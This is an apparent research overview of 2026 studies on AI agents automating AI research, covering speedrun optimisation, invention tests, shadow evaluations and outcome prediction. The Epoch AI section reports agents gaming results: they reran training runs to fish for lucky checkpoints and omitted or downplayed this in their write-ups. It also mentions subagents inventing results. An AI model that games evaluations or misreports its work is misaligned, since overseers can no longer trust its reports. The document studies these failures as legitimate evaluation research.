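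The contest's maintainer reviewed the improvements and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, which accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 found a useful way to load training data faster by measuring how long each part of a step took. One rejected change stopped training at the first step that reached the target loss, which is too fragile to be useful.

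METR's comparison assumes that people make steady progress, which was reasonable at the time because no new record between January 2025 and April 2026 had improved on the previous one by more than 8%. Then, in October 2026, one contributor cut the record time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. That is equivalent to about 178 successive gains of 1%, which would cost about $440,000 at METR's price. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the new method, which gives the model hints retrieved using n-grams, or short sequences of text. If human research occasionally produces ideas this large, an average over 15 ordinary months understates what people achieve in the long run.

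### Eight days without the internet

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran a larger test on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change the optimiser (which decides how each step adjusts the parameters), its settings and the model's starting values, but not the model's architecture or the data. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access.

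The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. An agent that got down to 2,945 steps would have closed half the gap. The table shows the best run of each of the ten leading models, using results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Fewest steps | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Days to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
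| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,058 | 28% | 34% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,105 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,110 | 17% | 26% | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,120 | 19% | 25% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,120 | 9% | 25% | 1.9 |

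GLM 5.2 closed 20% of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, two versions of Muse Spark, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 each closed between 7% and 12%.

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following 7.7 days, when its daily progress was about an eighth of the initial rate. Eight GPUs running for 8.7 days provide about 1,670 GPU-hours, roughly 40 times TasteVal's budget. At least one agent can therefore keep finding improvements for much longer than TasteVal tests. We can't tell from these runs whether people would have overtaken it, because nobody knows how much labour and compute went into the human record.

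Chance also affects the ranking. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising after about a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Opus 5 also had only a third as much time as Fable 5. Still, these two models led the others whether Prime Intellect compared them after equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text written, so their lead didn't come just from running more experiments.

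### How the better agents chose experiments

Almost all the models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the gap in their results mainly to how they tested those ideas. Weaker models often rejected a whole family of methods after one run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique, row normalisation, because of its own scaling bugs.

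Stronger models were more careful about which runs they repeated. They tested a borderline result with three random seeds, and did the eight runs required for a new record only when success looked likely. They also revisited old results. A change that does nothing with one recipe may help with another, so Opus 5 retested a setting it had already tuned and got a new record. Kimi K3 removed two parts of its record recipe after a newer change had made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tried pairs and found some that helped even though each change was harmful by itself.

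Agents that measured noise well tended to get better results. Prime Intellect had told the agents how much scores vary between repeats of the same recipe, but its figure was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 of those, the agent also found that scores vary much less when a recipe is repeated with the same seed than with a new one. It could then compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller gains with the same amount of compute.

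Some agents built small simulations to avoid runs that would use a lot of their budget, but the simulations could mislead them. Kimi K3 used one to improve a calculation inside the optimiser. The new calculation was far more accurate in the simulation but made the real model slightly worse, raising its loss from 3.287 to 3.289.

### Why the results differ so much

The results of three other projects seem hard to reconcile with these. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits a training program, trains for five minutes and keeps the changes that help. Cunningham and Shetty report that over about two days on one H100, it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from Intology, a developer of AI research agents, found that agents recovered only 9.3%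 of the progress people had made. Prime Intellect's earlier runs, described in its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), beat the human record at the time.

| Project | Starting point | Computing budget | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, March | Karpathy's training code | one H100 for about two days | about 11% faster |
| Prime Intellect, May | public optimiser track | about 14,000 H200-hours in total | 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for people |
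| METR, July | record 78 | about $10,000 per run, including inference | about 1.5% faster |
| Prime Intellect, August | tuned 3,290-step recipe | eight H200s for up to 8.7 days | 82% of the gap closed |
| NanoGPT-Bench | an earlier speedrun record | eight H100s for about 2.7 days | 9.3% of five months' progress |

The starting point probably explains most of the difference in results between autoresearch and METR's runs. Karpathy had already tuned autoresearch's code by hand, but far fewer people had worked on it than on METR's starting point, record 78, which followed 77 records by 36 contributors and some AI systems. By record 78, most of the easy improvements had already been made. Autoresearch's gains came largely from adjusting settings, and only about 3% of its attempts helped, so it mainly shows that an agent can cheaply search a long list of possible changes when easy improvements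 remain.

Access to other people's work matters at least as much as budget. In May, GPT-5.5 could read the contest's public submissions and got down to about 2,950 steps. In August, without them, it got down only to 3,234. The May agents also had a much larger budget and about 100 human interventions, so access doesn't account for the whole difference. But when Prime Intellect required ideas to be new, neither May agent improved on the baseline.

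A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. METR discarded earlier runs that started from a 2024 record because Opus 4.7 applied later improvements it already knew about. In Prime Intellect's August runs, the winning ingredients resembled published methods, and the models had different training cutoffs. Part of Fable 5's 82% may therefore come from recalling and testing known ideas well.

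A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. In one of the May runs, Claude sat idle for about 22 hours because it repeatedly decided it had finished and waited for instructions. METR's software prompted agents to continue because they often declared success early. NanoGPT-Bench found that agents spent most of their compute on tuning settings and rarely tried changing the algorithm, so more compute might have added little.

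The share of the gap that Fable 5 closed also depends on how strictly the recipes are tested. The contest accepts the August starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but that recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. The human record of 2,600 steps hadn't gone through that test. If the record also needed 40 more steps to pass, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap instead of 82%.

Newer models usually did better. METR and Prime Intellect both found larger gains for Opus 4.8 than for GPT-5.5, and Prime Intellect found even larger gains for Opus 5 and Fable 5, which METR didn't test. None of these runs used the leading models of autumn 2026, such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 was about 1.8 times as efficient as Opus 5 on TasteVal, so the results probably understate how much current agents gain from a long run. If agents' gains no longer shrink faster than people's as budgets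 grow, the two curves may never cross, and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if this held across AI research at the frontier, it would count as full automation by many definitions.

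## Inventing new methods and answering open questions

Nearly all the agents' successes so far come from problems with a clear score, where an agent can get far by adjusting and combining published techniques. Research also needs new techniques and answers to questions that nobody has found a way to score. Several groups tested agents on this kind of work in 2026, and the agents mostly failed, even though one of the same AI models was helping to solve an open problem in cryptography.

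### Tuning, combining and inventing

Tuning means changing only the settings of a training method, such as raising the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.03. Combining means using existing methods together, such as one paper's optimiser with another paper's rule for lowering the learning rate near the end of training. Inventing means adding a mechanism that nobody has used for that purpose before.

Muon, an optimiser from October 2024, is an example of an invented method. An ordinary optimiser computes an update for each matrix, or table, of parameters, but a few strong patterns often dominate that update and weaker ones have little effect. Muon rescales the update so that all its patterns have about the same strength. Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton-Schulz iteration, which takes only a few matrix multiplications. According to *An apple picking model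 for AI R&D*, Muon cut the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which is much older, so the distinction between combining and inventing is partly a matter of judgment. TasteVal's novelty labels make a similar distinction, and none of its submissions, from models or experts, counted as an invention.

An agent can be very efficient at tuning and combining methods without speeding up research much. Suppose a team spends six months of each year looking for new methods and six months tuning and combining them. An agent that tunes and combines ten times as fast cuts the year's work to 6.6 months, a speedup of about 1.8. However fast the agent does this, the speedup stays below 2 unless it also helps invent methods. The team also needs new methods to tune, because once people have tuned Muon's settings well, more tuning gains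 little until someone invents something else.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how widely these abilities can differ. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the same work. Epoch AI then asked Sol to invent a better post-training method.

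### Epoch AI's invention test

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can find an improvement as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. They withheld Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

Reinforcement learning on such tasks usually gives the model one number per attempt, such as 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. If a 200-line program crashes because of line 12, the zero doesn't show which line was at fault. SDPO also shows the model its failed attempt along with the error message, and checks which parts of the attempt the model now gives a low probability. It then trains the model to make those choices less often, even without the message. The model in effect acts as its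 own teacher, and learns much more from one failed attempt than it would from a single number.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours each, 75 times the budget of a TasteVal attempt. Neither agent had internet access. Each had to think of a new post-training technique, implement it, run experiments and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of its score came from steps the task didn't allow. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

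Both agents made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, which can make a useless method appear to work. Their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both agents also described their mechanisms at length, though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had built on.

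A company that used such agents would have to check every result, which takes researchers' time and, when training runs must be repeated, more GPU-hours. An exaggerated result can also waste later experiments if other agents build on it.

### Why the newer models' scores are hard to read

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, and both did better. But their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" but never mentioned the method in its account of the work. Its score is therefore very weak evidence of whether it could have invented SDPO.

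The results are more informative about carrying out an idea. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still didn't match the published gain. An agent that can't get a method working even when given the paper would probably also reject some of its own good ideas, because a bug or bad setting can make a good idea look useless.

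Owen and Bye compared the agents with a finished paper, not with people who had the same 3,000 GPU-hours, so Sol's score of 15% doesn't mean that it is 15% as good as a human researcher. Epoch AI also chose SDPO after it had already succeeded. If 50 research groups looked for a better post-training method that year, most presumably found something less useful than SDPO or nothing at all. The test shows that these agents couldn't match a good human result with a fairly large budget, but not how often a person would have.

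### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that had no score to improve. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question, and researchers who had written the original paper reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

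One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes in the data and work without access to the right answers.

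The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for inference, a separate GPU budget and full internet access. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. The engineering went much better than expected. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

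On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections. They liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on those ideas after weak tests. The alarm paper tried only a handful of signals before concluding that the model's internal workings offered no useful ones.

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures:

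| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what publishable research requires | Drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design | Answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
| Ineffective backtracking | Rechecked details but never started again with a new approach |
| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of the inference budget unspent |
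| Instruction drift | Stopped following rules on exploration time, paper length and outside reviews |

Backtracking and awareness of resources are most directly relevant to how agents use experiments. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. The personality agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. It never properly tested its other candidate methods, which might have been better.

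Poor judgment also wasted experiments, because the agents' early tests were too small to detect a real effect. Suppose an agent has three good ideas, and each test has a 30% chance of showing that an idea works. If it drops every idea that fails one test, it will lose all three about a third of the time. If each test had an 80% chance instead, it would lose all three less than 1% of the time. The agents also began with their most ambitious ideas, so they dropped those first. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up an idea, its remaining ideas were smaller and duller.

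The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents fixed the easy ones. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol made the opposite mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It began testing its main candidate at a larger scale only after it had spent most of the money. Sol found a real dataset with the right kind of change in it, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But Sol also ended with a negative finding and no new method.

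Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Five times, a subagent (a helper that the main agent started) invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught every case. The main agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The lack of a score may have helped, since rerunning an experiment until the result is good by luck is most tempting when a single number decides success.

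The comparison with the original authors is uneven because they spent months on their papers and used far more GPU-hours. Few people could write a good NeurIPS paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the Opus 4.8 agents didn't use the resources they had, and that the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. This reply is convincing for those two runs, but less so for Sol, which ran out of money for inference.

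The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. But such clear rejections would be hard to explain by bias alone, especially since the agents' own reviewer also recommended rejecting the papers.

### MLS-Bench and ResearchGym

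*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 140 tasks in 12 areas, from language models to robotics. In each task, the agent can change only one part of a system, such as the optimiser or the training objective. It can't gain by making the model larger or training for longer, because the benchmark restricts both. The agent also sees the code of at least three strong human methods, so recalling a published method is unlikely to be enough.

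A new method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. Lyu and colleagues combine the settings with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that works in only some of them. If a method scores 0.8 in two settings and 0.1 in a third, its average is 0.57 but its geometric mean is 0.4, below the score of the best human method. An agent therefore gains little by tuning its method to one dataset.

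The agents were far from reliably beating the human methods, and they were better at tuning than at inventing. Human experts who reviewed the submissions found that truly new mechanisms were rare and often poorly justified. Lyu and colleagues also gave agents more search, more compute and more background information, but none of these was enough on its own. The agents could propose methods, but they had trouble planning tests, dividing up a limited number of trials and interpreting the results.

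*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used a design closer to Epoch AI's. It removed the new method from the code of five award-winning papers from 2025 and left the data, the older methods and the scoring program. An agent based on GPT-5 then had up to 24 hours on one GPU to find a method better than the older ones. The agent succeeded in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its progress levelled off after about nine hours.

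The successful run beat both the published human solution and the older methods at explaining the predictions of models that work with time series, such as medical measurements. So GPT-5 could already produce a result at that level in early 2026, but not reliably.

This low success rate matters less when runs are cheap. Each run had an inference budget of $10 to $20, so all 15 cost at most about $300, and the scoring program identified the successful one automatically. If each run took 3,000 GPU-hours, as in Epoch AI's test, 15 runs would cost about $90,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

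### Small samples and older models

These results come from tiny samples. Epoch AI withheld one method, and Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time.

Larger tests had similar results. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a study that found integrity problems in 114 of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. None of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 machine-learning research challenges on which agents had 12 hours with H100 GPUs. The agents had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

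AI-written papers have sometimes passed peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system whose manuscript passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so its bar is much lower than that of the main NeurIPS conference. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that reviewers at AI conferences often disagree, and that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

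A better objection is that the AI models tested are old. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the five models that Lyu and colleagues ran on all 140 tasks, including Claude Opus 4.6, are also well behind the best current ones. Opus 5.5 chose experiments much more efficiently than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal. If that ability carries over to open questions, a shadow evaluation with Opus 5.5 should go better. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but companies have already released stronger models.

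Epoch AI's result may also understate what Fable 5 can do. Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use it. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, they partly explain the result. The limits can't have blocked all such work, since Fable 5 had the best result in Prime Intellect's NanoGPT runs.

Tests of invention will probably always lag behind the newest models. Once AI companies train on the paper describing a withheld method, researchers need another method that is unpublished or very recent. Each shadow evaluation also takes days of work from experts on the exact question. As a result, the current evidence is good for agents from mid-2026 but weak for those from December.

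### Checking a proof and checking a training method

AI produced original results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026. Scientific American describes an open problem in cryptography that two groups solved with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that got 15% in Epoch AI's test. In one group, Ragavan had the system work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. After several rounds it produced a proof that Ragavan believed was sound. The other group, Ananth and Sahai, used software from UCLA that helps AI models develop and criticise possible solutions. Their paper credits the model with the construction and the main ideas of the proof.

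Proofs are easier to check than new post-training methods, which could explain much of the contrast. A mathematician can find a mistake in a proof by reading it, and if the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step. To find out whether a new post-training method works, someone has to train models with it, and the results will be noisy.

Suppose only one in 100 of an agent's ideas works, and testing a training method takes 100 GPU-hours. With 3,000 GPU-hours, the agent can run 30 tests and has a 26% chance of trying at least one idea that works. An expert whose ideas work one time in 10 would have a 96% chance with the same compute. If each test took almost no compute, the agent could try 1,000 ideas and would almost certainly succeed, unless they were all variations on the same mistake.

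Noise makes the agent's position worse. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 1.5 of the agent's 30 ideas will appear to work by chance, five times the 0.3 real successes it can expect. A correct proof checker, by contrast, never accepts a bad proof, so an agent can make thousands of failed attempts without any being mistaken for a success.

There are other possible explanations. The cryptography problem had a precise statement, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. AI companies can also train models on huge numbers of math problems whose answers a computer can check, but can't easily do the same with research projects that take weeks. Ragavan also supervised the system every two hours, which might have prevented some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw.

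Some parts of AI research are also quick to check, and AI has done better on those. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a system that wrote a faster version of a small GPU program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A computer can test such a program for speed and correctness very quickly. The new version was more than 15% better than the best human one, although experts thought its strategy was similar to what the best people already did. When only a long training run can test an idea, an agent can't make up for a low success rate by trying more ideas, so it needs to be right more often about which ones are worth running.

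## Predicting an experiment's result instead of running it

An agent doesn't need to run an experiment if it already knows the result. Predicting a result uses inference compute, but usually far less than the training run would take, so good predictions save compute. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best AI models picked promising ideas well above chance, and sometimes better than researchers did. Their predictions are still too unreliable to replace most experiments, and extra thinking has usually improved them less than extra data has.

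### Ten ideas, one of which works

Suppose an agent has ten ideas for improving a training recipe, only one of them works, and testing each takes 100 GPU-hours. If the agent tests them in random order and stops when it finds the one that works, it needs 5.5 runs on average.

Now suppose a model ranks the ideas first, and places the good idea above any given bad one 80% of the time. On average, 20% of the nine bad ideas, or 1.8, will rank above the good one. The agent therefore needs 2.8 runs on average, which saves 270 GPU-hours. Even if the ranking took 10 GPU-hours of inference, the agent would still save 260.

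With n ideas and a pairwise accuracy of p, the average number of runs is

runs = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − p)

| Pairwise accuracy | Runs with 10 ideas | Runs with 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5 | 501 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 401 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 301 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 201 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 101 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 11 |

On a long list, halving the prediction error rate halves the number of runs. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the number of runs by a larger factor than raising it from guessing to 90%.

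If the agent can run only three experiments, it finds the good idea 30% of the time by picking at random. If it tests the model's top three instead, it finds the good idea about 74% of the time at 80% accuracy, provided the model's mistakes about different bad ideas are independent. They may not be, because a good idea that looks strange could rank below all nine bad ones, and the agent would never try it.

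Prediction also helps an agent skip experiments whose results it can already foresee, since running them would probably teach it little.

### How well models foresee results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction on 1,173 experiments from four of TasteVal's tasks. A model read the task, the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then predicted that experiment's score. They measured errors relative to how much scores had typically changed between experiments.

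Predicting that each score would match the last one gave an average error of 0.61. Jaffe and Sherburn also reran 24 experiments nine times each, and estimated from the variation that even a perfect forecaster would be off by 0.21. Models have closed about half of this gap, which puts their error near 0.41. If scores usually move by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, an error of 0.41 is about 0.008 in score.

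The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on that trend models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. TasteVal's compute multiplier has recently doubled every three months, so better score prediction probably isn't the main reason for its growth. The estimate of 0.21 leaves out differences in how the Coder implements the same description, so models may be closer to the real limit than the test suggests.

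Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 changes to small machine-learning programs and asked five models to predict their effects. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the real results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea that a predictor ranks first achieves √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5.

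These results may slightly overstate how well the models predict. Half of the changes came from prompts for plausible ideas that would make the score worse. Telling those apart from real attempts to improve it is probably easier than choosing among ideas that an agent expects to work. But each change ran only once, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be due to noise in the results.

Two studies compared models with people. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked both groups which of three training recipes for an artificial dataset would work best. Leading models were right about 76% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers, who each answered 50 of the 500 questions, averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%.

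The models did much better on some questions than others. The leading models got 85% to 87% right when only the optimiser differed, but 58% to 61% when only the architecture did. On the architecture questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 38% and the best person scored 65%. The models also gave too little weight to the data. When Ren and colleagues changed only the dataset and this changed which recipe won, accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%.

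In an earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from published papers and let it search the literature. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, whereas models without this training did no better than chance. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29 (64.4%) and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%).

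The system was right 63.6% of the time on a small set of unpublished ideas. By the formula above, that accuracy would cut the search through ten ideas from 5.5 runs to about 4.3. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than it would be at the system's 77% accuracy on published work.

### Steering an agent's compute

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) used predictions to guide an agent while it worked. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. Normally it writes one new solution at a time and runs it. With a research preference model, the agent writes 15 candidates, the model compares them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner runs in full. One version of the model only reads the candidates and the results so far. Another can also run pilot experiments of up to five minutes before deciding.

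The unguided agent's average score was 0.684, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Reading alone raised the score to 0.711, and pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Both versions reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours, saving more than a third of the time. The time measured for the reading-only version excludes inference, which took 0.66 hours in 24. Including it lowers that version's final score slightly, to 0.708.

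Foster and colleagues also tried running all 15 candidates at each step and keeping the best, without counting the extra compute. This raised the score to 0.748, so the version with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain from choosing the best candidate. To get much further, the agent would need better candidates or a search that looks more than one step ahead.

An agent can also start several runs and predict from their early results which ones are worth finishing. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records of 682 real training runs. Models used each run's code, settings and first 20% to predict the rest of the run.

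In ten groups of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run per group to continue. On average, the gap between its choice's final loss and the best in the group was within 1% of the group's range of final losses. An agent that kept the runs leading at the 20% mark would have had to finish a quarter or half of all the runs to do as well. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore saved 34% of the training budget on one set of groups and 43% on the other. Its forecasts gave no such saving on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

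The models could sometimes predict effects that the early results didn't show. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of runs that differed by a code change, which took effect only after the first 20% of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs. But every pair tested the same change, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36 independent ones.

Failures were much harder to predict. When the monitors were allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, only one caught at least half of the failing runs in advance, and it used the same measurement that had defined many of the failures. *MLE-World* (2026), which describes a model trained to predict experiment outcomes, reports that code failures are hard to foresee partly because a one-line difference can produce a different error.

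### Agents judging their own proposals

The studies above mostly gave models a list of ideas to judge. In Kanke (2026), *rTaste*, agents based on six models read recent papers and proposed their own small experiments, five at a time. They ranked each set and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold the agent had set. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, which made it possible to check whether the low-ranked ones were worth running.

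The agents' forecasts had an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments had passed. But designing an experiment didn't seem to help an agent predict its result. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, did about as well.

The agents' rankings were less useful. In 38% of cases, the agent's top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% for a random choice. But the experiment the agent had written down first did almost as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write obvious follow-ups first and then rank the experiments in roughly the order they had written them.

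Kanke didn't test people on the same papers, so the results can't show whether researchers would rank their own ideas better. The auditors were AI models, and two of the three were among the six models in the study. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they might have ranked more carefully if low-ranked experiments were going to be dropped.

### Agreeing with experts and being right

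In *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of AI safety proposals, while the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. Baig and colleagues had to select carefully to get agreement that high. At first, the researchers agreed on 53% of pairs. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgments raised this to 68%. The proposals in each of the final 92 pairs also had to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale.

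Fable 5's 60% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so the model may be doing little better than guessing. It scored 69% on 74 pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions. Part of its difficulty may be in comparing proposals that address the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on those pairs, models focus too much on how directly a proposal answers the question.

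Nobody ran the proposals in *TASTE*, so the test can't show whether the researchers preferred the ones that would have worked. Wen and colleagues did have results for their pairs, and the experts' majority vote was right no more often than a coin flip, so an agent that copied the majority perfectly would have saved no experiments on those pairs. The experts didn't agree much either. Each agreed with the majority of five 75% of the time on average, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

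Still, expert agreement may be the best available measure for some research. A proposal about the risks of future AI systems might have no result that anyone can check for years. An agent that chooses such projects well could be very valuable, but accurately predicting training scores wouldn't show that an agent has this ability.

### Could thinking replace experiments?

If more thinking kept making predictions better, a company could work around a shortage of experimental compute by spending more on inference. TasteVal gives some support for this. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

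Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a set-up that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often wrote numerical predictions before seeing results, and listed conditions for stopping a run early. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute as it was on the ordinary maximum setting, but cost 53% more in total. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

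Even if the gain is real, the extra thinking cost 53% more, while letting the ordinary agent run 1.38 times as long to get the same gain would presumably cost only about 38% more. The extra thinking makes sense only if experimental compute is harder to get than inference compute, and both may come from the same stock of chips.

Other tests suggest that predictors are limited more by missing information than by thinking time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 experimental records that had taken about 172,000 H100-hours to produce. They measured how closely a model's predicted ranking of new changes to a small language model matched the actual ranking. Raising the model's effort from low to maximum improved the match only slightly, while giving it past records improved it a lot.

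| Test | With more thinking | With more information |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, match between rankings | 0.609 to 0.648, from low to maximum effort | 0.609 to 0.892, from past records at low effort |
| Zhao and colleagues, predicting the rest of a run | score changed by at most 0.11, at 2 to 18 times the cost | error fell by 39% when the model saw three related runs |
| Foster and colleagues, pairwise accuracy | at most 67% for one model, 69% for three combined | 78.5% after a five-minute pilot |

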